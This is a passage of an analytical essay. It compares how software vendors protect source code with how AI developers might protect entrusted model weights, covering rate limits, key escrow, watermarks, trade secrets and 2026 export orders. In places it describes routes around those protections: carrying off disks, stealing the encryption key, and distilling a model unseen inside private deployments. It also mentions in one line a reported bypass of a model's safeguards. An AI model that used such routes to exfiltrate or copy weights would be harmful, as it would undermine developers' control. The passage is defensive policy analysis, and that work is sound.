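seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights. The size of Claude is not public, so the table uses Mistral Large 4, which takes up 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits per weight:

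| What leaves | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1.05 terabytes | 23 hours | 97 days |
| The same weights quantised to 4 bits | 12 hours | 49 days |
| Source code, 20 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| An encryption key, 32 bytes | under a millisecond | under a millisecond |

A limit of 1 Mbit/s on outgoing data is a practical way to protect weights because a model's answers are much smaller than the model. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, 1 Mbit/s can carry roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about a thousand people to receive answers at the same time. Images and large files would need more. AWS's equipment would have to enforce the limit, since a dishonest customer could remove a limit on its own network. The same limit would not protect the source code, which is small enough for a thief to send out in minutes.

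Someone inside the building can avoid the limit by removing a disk. A two-terabyte drive fits in a coat pocket and can hold the whole model. Encryption defends against this, because the disk contains only the encrypted file from the first of the five steps. But a thief with the disk then needs only the key, K, which is 32 bytes long, so no practical limit on the connection would delay its theft. The model's size therefore helps the developer only while a thief cannot carry off the encrypted copy.

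### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That February, Anthropic had similarly accused three Chinese developers, counting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have looked unusual, but Anthropic could connect the accounts because it could see the traffic.

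Under Amazon's privacy promise, Anthropic cannot see the traffic in an AI Factory. Amazon makes a similar promise about two OpenAI models on Bedrock. This privacy appeals to customers such as banks, but it would also hide a customer that was collecting Claude's answers to train its own model. AWS may know how heavily a customer uses the machines, but heavy use alone would not look suspicious, because customers install an AI Factory for heavy use.

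Limiting the connection's speed would hardly help. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes of text, which would take nine hours to send at 1 Mbit/s, compared with 97 days for the weights. If the customer trained its model in the building, it would not even need to send the answers out.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model immediately, while distillation produces only an inexact copy. The new model learns mainly what the collected answers contain, and its developer still has to pay for training and start from a reasonably good model. Distillation is still easier than its nearest equivalent in software. A competitor can learn a lot by watching how Microsoft Word behaves, but must then hire programmers to write a word processor. With enough of a model's answers, training software can do much of the equivalent work.

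## Which code-sharing practices work for weights and which mislead

Vendors protect secret source code with precautions that either make it hard to copy or limit the damage once a copy gets out. The precautions against copying mostly work for weights too, with some changes, because weights and code are both files and can be taken in the same way. The precautions that limit damage mostly fail for weights, because they rely on the stolen copy losing its value or on its holder wanting fixes from the vendor.

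### Who may handle the file

Microsoft, the American courts and the centre at Banbury all let only approved people see source code. The list of approved people can be short because only a few specialists need to read the code. It can be even shorter for weights. A bank's staff need a model's answers but not the file, so the list can include only people who maintain the machines or may enter the room. Mistral's model leaked through an employee of an early customer, who could copy it like any other file.

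*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, gave similar advice. The security engineer Alec Muffett quotes its recommendations at length in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. RAND wanted developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, authorise fewer people to use them, guard against dishonest insiders and use confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs. Developers have since adopted some of this. Anthropic limited the rate at which data can leave its systems, and Amazon sells confidential computing. But the AI Factories offer and the delivery to Los Alamos both put copies in new places, against RAND's advice. The physical attacks of 2025 also showed that confidential computing protects weights less well in a customer's building than in a guarded cloud data centre.

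Logs carry over as well. A court's list of everyone who viewed the source code helps to trace a leak, and a custody log for weights can do the same by recording every copy, every machine that received the key and every repair. A developer also needs a usage log of what people asked the model, which code-sharing agreements never required. Many customers will refuse to show it to the developer, but they can still make it hard to falsify. For each new entry eₙ, the machine computes

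hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ),

where H is a hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the result for the previous entry. The customer sends the developer only the latest value each day. If somebody later alters an old entry, all the values after it change and no longer match those the developer received. An inspector with the right clearance can then read the log and confirm that nobody rewrote it. This does not reveal an entry that the machine never wrote, so the logging program itself needs attestation.

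### Reading rooms and disclosure in parts

A supervised reading room suits source code because an expert can find a flaw without taking the code away. The practice also works for inspecting weights, but only if inspectors can run and retrain the model on the developer's machines. It misleads when developers apply it to customers, who want to use the model all day in their own work.

Vendors also disclose code in parts. Microsoft selects which Windows code officials may see, and the court order allows printouts of limited portions. A single function can be useful to read on its own, although reviewers could not rebuild Huawei's products from its partial deliveries. Half the layers of a model are of little use to an inspector, because the model's behaviour depends on all of them.

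A developer could still protect a model by splitting it and running the last layers on its own machines. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or 16,384 bytes at 16 bits per number. A site processing 1,000 tokens per second would have to send the developer about 131 megabits per second. A bank could afford that connection, but someone might be able to recover the text its staff had typed from the numbers it sent, and the model would stop whenever the link failed. Someone who stole most of the layers might also be able to train replacements for the rest. Leaving out abilities is usually better than leaving out layers. For instance, the developer could give the bank a model that was never trained on virology.

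### Escrow when the developer fails

A bank that relies on one model will want to know what happens if the developer goes bankrupt. For ordinary software, the usual answer is escrow. If the vendor of the bank's payment program fails, the escrow agent releases the source code to the bank. The program still runs, but a new tax rule or a security flaw will eventually require changes, so the bank hires programmers to learn the code and maintain it for as long as the bank needs it. The release harms almost nobody, since the vendor has stopped trading and the code gives the bank no power over other people.

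Weights would be useful to the bank sooner than source code. With suitable hardware and the short program that runs the model, the bank could restore the service within days without anyone needing to understand the weights. The weights don't degrade, and the bank could fine-tune the model to handle a new form or use a different tone.

But it could not maintain the model the way it maintains the payment program. Nobel and colleagues contrast weights with the free operating-system code from which Apple built Darwin, the foundation of macOS. Apple had the source code, so it could develop the system in its own direction. Someone with only the weights may be unable to remove a flaw that comes from the model's architecture or training data. Nobel and colleagues note that they may have to ask the original developer to fix it, but in an escrow case that developer has gone.

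The deposit could also include the training data and programs. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. But the failed developer may not have had the right to pass on all of that data, and much of the material would reveal how it built its other models. Training gpt-oss-120b again would cost millions of dollars in processor time, and a leading closed model would probably cost far more. The agent can test deposited source code by building the program, and deposited weights by running them and comparing the answers with the live service, but it could fully test the training material only by training the model again.

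Release is also riskier for weights than for code. Each customer with an escrow agreement would receive a complete, working model that nobody could recall. The number of copies would increase just as the developer's filters, investigators and account bans disappeared with the company. The insolvency administrator would probably object to the release, since the weights might be the most valuable asset left to sell.

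A safer arrangement would keep the weights sealed and put the key in escrow:

1. The developer installs the encrypted weights at the customer's site and releases the key K only to machines running an approved program.
2. It picks a random number K₁ of the same length and computes K₂ = K ⊕ K₁, where ⊕ gives 0 for each pair of bits that match and 1 for each pair that differ. The escrow agent gets K₁ and a second custodian, such as a regulator, gets K₂. Either half alone reveals nothing about K.
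3. If the developer fails, both custodians confirm this and recover the key as K₁ ⊕ K₂ inside a protected key service.
4. The service goes on releasing K to the approved machines for a fixed period, perhaps a year, while the customer moves to another model.
5. At the end of that period, the custodians delete their halves and the approved program shuts down.

This would give the bank the continuity it needs without giving it a file that someone could steal. It would cost more than storing source code in a vault, because someone has to repair the approved program, update the filters and watch for misuse during that year. The fixed period is reasonable only because other suppliers exist. A bank can probably move to another language model in months, most of them spent on testing, while replacing its payment program may take years.

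The escrow contract also has to define failure narrowly, so that it covers insolvency and abandonment but not a government-ordered suspension. According to the timeline in National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a US export order led Anthropic to disable two models for all users in June 2026, and access to one of them, Fable 5, returned after 19 days. If a foreign bank's contract had required the release of the weights after 14 days without service, the escrow agent would have had to hand them over while the order still required a licence.

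### Hashes and watermarks

File hashes work at least as well for weights as for code, because the inspector and the customer can use the same file. The developer should publish a separate hash for each quantised version and for the program that runs it, since a change to either can alter the model's behaviour.

A hash is less useful for finding leaked copies. A website could block uploads that match the hash of a stolen model, but changing one weight out of a trillion would produce a new hash and get the file past the block.

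Watermarks survive such changes much better and are easier to hide in weights than in source code, where a thief can rename things, rearrange lines and delete comments. But a watermark does not stop a copy from running, so the developer should treat it as evidence for a claim against the customer and plan for a leak separately.

### Patches and penalties

Patching is the most misleading precedent. It works after source code leaks because the people at risk want the fix, but people misusing a stolen model don't want to install one. The developer must instead repair what the model might attack and change its own hosted version.

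A contract penalty works when the customer can pay and expects to be caught. If a dishonest customer could sell a copy for an amount g, and the developer would trace the leak with probability q, a penalty F outweighs the gain only if

qF > g.

If a company could sell the weights for $10 million and the sale had a 10% chance of being traced (both figures are invented), the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. A watermark that raised the chance to 50% would reduce this to $20 million. The calculation applies to a company deciding whether to sell, but has little bearing on an employee who leaks the weights out of enthusiasm or a thief who never signed the contract.

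When source code leaks, the vendor bears most of the loss and can sue for it. If criminals use stolen weights for fraud or hacking, much of the loss falls on people who have no contract with anyone involved. A developer could require the customer to insure against such losses or to pay for investigating them. Contracts are weakest against a government. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions in 2026, the Department of Defense excluded it from national security work.

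### Scrutiny by many readers

Anyone may read the code of free software and propose a fix, a safeguard that closed software lacks. Intel and AMD, for example, improve Linux to help it run on their processors, and everyone else benefits.

Nobel and colleagues think part of this carries over to models with published weights. Researchers anywhere can test such a model for bias or harmful advice without the developer's permission. But while a programmer who finds a bug in source code can often work out why it occurs, outsiders can only guess why a chatbot overuses the word "delve". One guess is that its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders also cannot confidently propose a change to the weights, because they cannot predict everything else it would affect. Nobel and colleagues add that a model that is hard to build on may also be harder to misuse.

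In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put more emphasis on what sharing models and sharing code have in common. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, its leads on open-source security, Cable and Black, wrote that free software had faced similar arguments in the 1990s. Security specialists had also debated for decades whether to publish tools that help both attackers and defenders, and most had concluded that publishing helped defenders more, partly because attackers would often get the tools anyway. Cable and Black wanted sites that distribute models to adopt the security principles that CISA had helped write for sites that distribute code.

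Their argument depends on a distinction between harm that whoever runs the model intends and harm they do not. When the organisation running a model does not want the harm, as when a power company's model has a security flaw, the lessons from software apply well, because the organisation will look for flaws and welcome repairs. When whoever runs the model intends the harm, Cable and Black accept that such people will get round many protections, and they recommend filtering the training data and making other software harder to attack. Their case for continuity is therefore strongest where the holder of the weights is honest.

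They also warned that users of a model published without its training data have limited ability to understand or correct its vulnerabilities. CISA turned this warning into advice for federal agencies on 30 July 2026. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, its guide tells agencies to approach "open source" AI differently from other open-source software because the licences do not require enough transparency to judge whether a model is trustworthy. If the training data and process are not available, agencies should treat the model as proprietary software of incomplete origin, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Black, who had left CISA by then, welcomed the guide.

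A closed model installed on a customer's premises gets even less scrutiny than a published one. The developer can partly make up for this by paying outsiders to find faults in the hosted version and by giving independent testers white-box access on its own machines.

| Practice | Why it works for code | Does the reason hold for weights? | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for named, vetted people | Few people need to read it | Yes, even more so | Cover administrators and the machine room; give customers no plain copy |
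| Logs and custody records | They help to trace a leak | Yes, for custody | Add usage logs that nobody can quietly rewrite |
| Supervised reading room | Experts can check code without taking it away | For inspectors, but not for customers | Let inspectors run and retrain the model on the developer's machines |
| Disclosure in parts | One function can make sense alone | No | Leave out abilities instead of layers |
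| Escrow | The customer can maintain the product | Only partly: it can run the model but not rebuild it | Put the key in escrow, for a limited time |
| File hashes | They identify a release | Yes | Hash every version and the program that runs it |
| Watermarks | They can identify the source of a leak | Yes, often better | Use a different mark for each customer |
| Patching after a leak | Those at risk want the fix | No, if the holder intends harm | Repair likely targets and the hosted model |
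| Contract penalties | The vendor bears most of the loss and can sue | Only partly: strangers may be harmed | Add watermarks and insurance; do not rely on penalties against governments |
| Scrutiny by many readers | Readers can find and repair the cause | Only partly: they can find faults in published models | Use independent testers and bounties |

### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright protects source code as a written work, and usually the binary too. Anthropic could therefore have copies of Claude Code removed from GitHub without proving how each user got one. Protection for weights is less certain because American copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the numbers. A developer could argue that its staff chose the data and the method, much as a photographer chooses the scene and lets the camera record it. It is unclear which view will prevail, so a takedown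 notice for leaked weights has a weaker legal basis than one for leaked code.

Trade-secret law is a better fit. In the United States it does not require an author, and it protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model can meet this test as easily as source code can, and a developer that entrusts them to a customer can keep the protection by imposing a duty of confidence. Even if vetted staff, logs and locked rooms fail to prevent a theft, they help show in court that the owner took reasonable measures.

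Trade secret protection ends once the information is generally known. A developer can sue the employee who leaked the weights, but will have much more trouble suing a stranger who downloads them a year later. The law also allows competitors to take a product apart to learn how it works. A company accused of distillation might argue that it did something similar with a model's answers, so the developer also needs a contract term forbidding distillation.

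### Export control

In the 1990s American export law treated encryption software much like a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share even the paper describing his program. His case and later ones gave source code legal protection that makes it harder for the government to stop people from publishing it. But Rozenshtein notes that in 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it.

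If Rozenshtein is right that weights mainly instruct machines, the government has more freedom to restrict the publication of weights than of source code. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who distributes weights as a political protest. This difference between weights and code matters less when a developer entrusts weights to one customer under a confidentiality agreement, because that is a private delivery of a product and hardly an exchange of ideas.

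The US Department of Commerce created a control for this situation in January 2025. The Federal Register summary describes it as covering the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would reach the threshold after training on about 170 trillion tokens. The department did not think any existing model had reached it.

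Above the threshold, a developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and officials would by default have refused one for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights trained abroad with certain American chips. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

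Published weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best published one. A developer could therefore have put its weights on the internet without a licence, but would have needed one to give the same file to a single Turkish bank. These rules make more sense if officials wanted to protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones than if they wanted to keep the file out of foreign hands.

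On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement decision to Congress.

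The department finally released a formal rescission on 16 November 2026, which expressly covers the controls on weights, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It was due to take effect on publication, expected three days later. The new rule concentrates on chips. Suppliers will need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and for many shipments to five more countries, including Brazil. An AI Factory for Petrobras might therefore need a licence for its processors, though Amazon might be able to use the rule's exemption for some American recipients.

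Developers are still subject to export law after the end of the general control. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those Anthropic employed, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Gold (2026) writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

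The legal basis for the order was new because the Commerce Department treated a whole model as controlled technology and remote use of the model as an export (law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq). The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Mayer Brown describes one court challenge, but the customer who brought it dropped the case after the department withdrew the order, so no court decided the question (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

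Sending a file of weights to another country fits the ordinary meaning of "export" much better than answering questions from abroad does. An order like the one in June could therefore have a firmer basis if it concerned entrusted weights, but it would be harder to carry out. Anthropic could switch off its own service within hours, but for a copy in Turkey it would depend on Amazon to stop the machines or on the customer to delete the file.

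The order ended on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to address security risks in the models and to inform the government of any malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. That promise would be hard to keep in installations where Anthropic cannot see the prompts.

### Will guarding weights fail as guarding Unix did?

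Muffett thinks most of this effort is futile. He writes that RAND's advice would suit a company's staff database, but that trying to guard something as important as leading AI models will fail, as it did with Unix source code, cryptography and music. He expects those who share most openly and improve fastest to win.

Muffett knows the Unix case best. AT&T owned this operating system, and universities needed its source code for research. They received it under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored the terms, and enthusiasts passed copies around. He thinks he still has some of the printouts. The restrictions caused trouble for about 20 years, until Linux became a credible free replacement around 1995 and most commercial versions of Unix declined.

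The copying of Unix shows that contracts alone don't keep a secret when many people have plain copies, and Mistral's and Meta's leaks fit that pattern. But Unix declined because other programmers wrote a free substitute, which would have done just as much damage if AT&T's code had never leaked. Muffett's AI examples differ in the same way. He begins with the first public leak of a major technology company's model, apparently Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and ends with hobbyists running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. That size matches DeepSeek's large models, whose weights the company had published for anyone to use.

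Free substitutes for closed models are arriving faster than Linux did. The National Law Review article cites American government tests in which one Chinese open-weight model was about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026, and another was comparable in July to an American model about six months old. Chinese models also handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Muffett had named China first among the countries that could benefit from openness, and events have supported him on that point.

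A stolen copy of Unix did not help anyone design a weapon or defraud strangers. If a closed model can be used to do serious harm, keeping its weights secret for six months gives other people time to prepare, even if everyone has an equivalent afterwards. Open substitutes are also less certain for models than for code. Volunteers could write Linux on ordinary computers, but an open-weight model comparable to the closed ones needs a company or government that will pay for the training and then give away the result.

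Cryptography is a weaker parallel. The ideas behind an encryption program are short enough to print, and a good mathematician can rediscover them. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, and people abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the program. A 50-gigabyte model printed as digits, at 3,000 characters a page, would fill about 33 million pages, though it fits easily on a disk drive. Someone who knows how a model works still has to copy its weights or pay for the training. Strong encryption also mainly protects its users, so its spread did less harm than officials had feared.

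Music is the closest parallel once a developer has many customers. Every buyer of a record has to be able to hear it, and a single good copy is enough to supply everyone. If the chance of a leak at each site is q per year, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n sites is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With an invented q of 1%, this comes to about 10% for ten sites, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.9% for a thousand. The record companies had millions of sites and could not inspect any of them. A developer that entrusts its weights to ten customers, in sealed machines it can locate, is in a far better position, but it loses that advantage if it sells the arrangement to everyone as an ordinary product.

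No lock on the weights can prevent distillation, which trains another model on the original model's outputs. Similarly, even a perfectly sealed music player can't prevent someone from recording its sound with a microphone.
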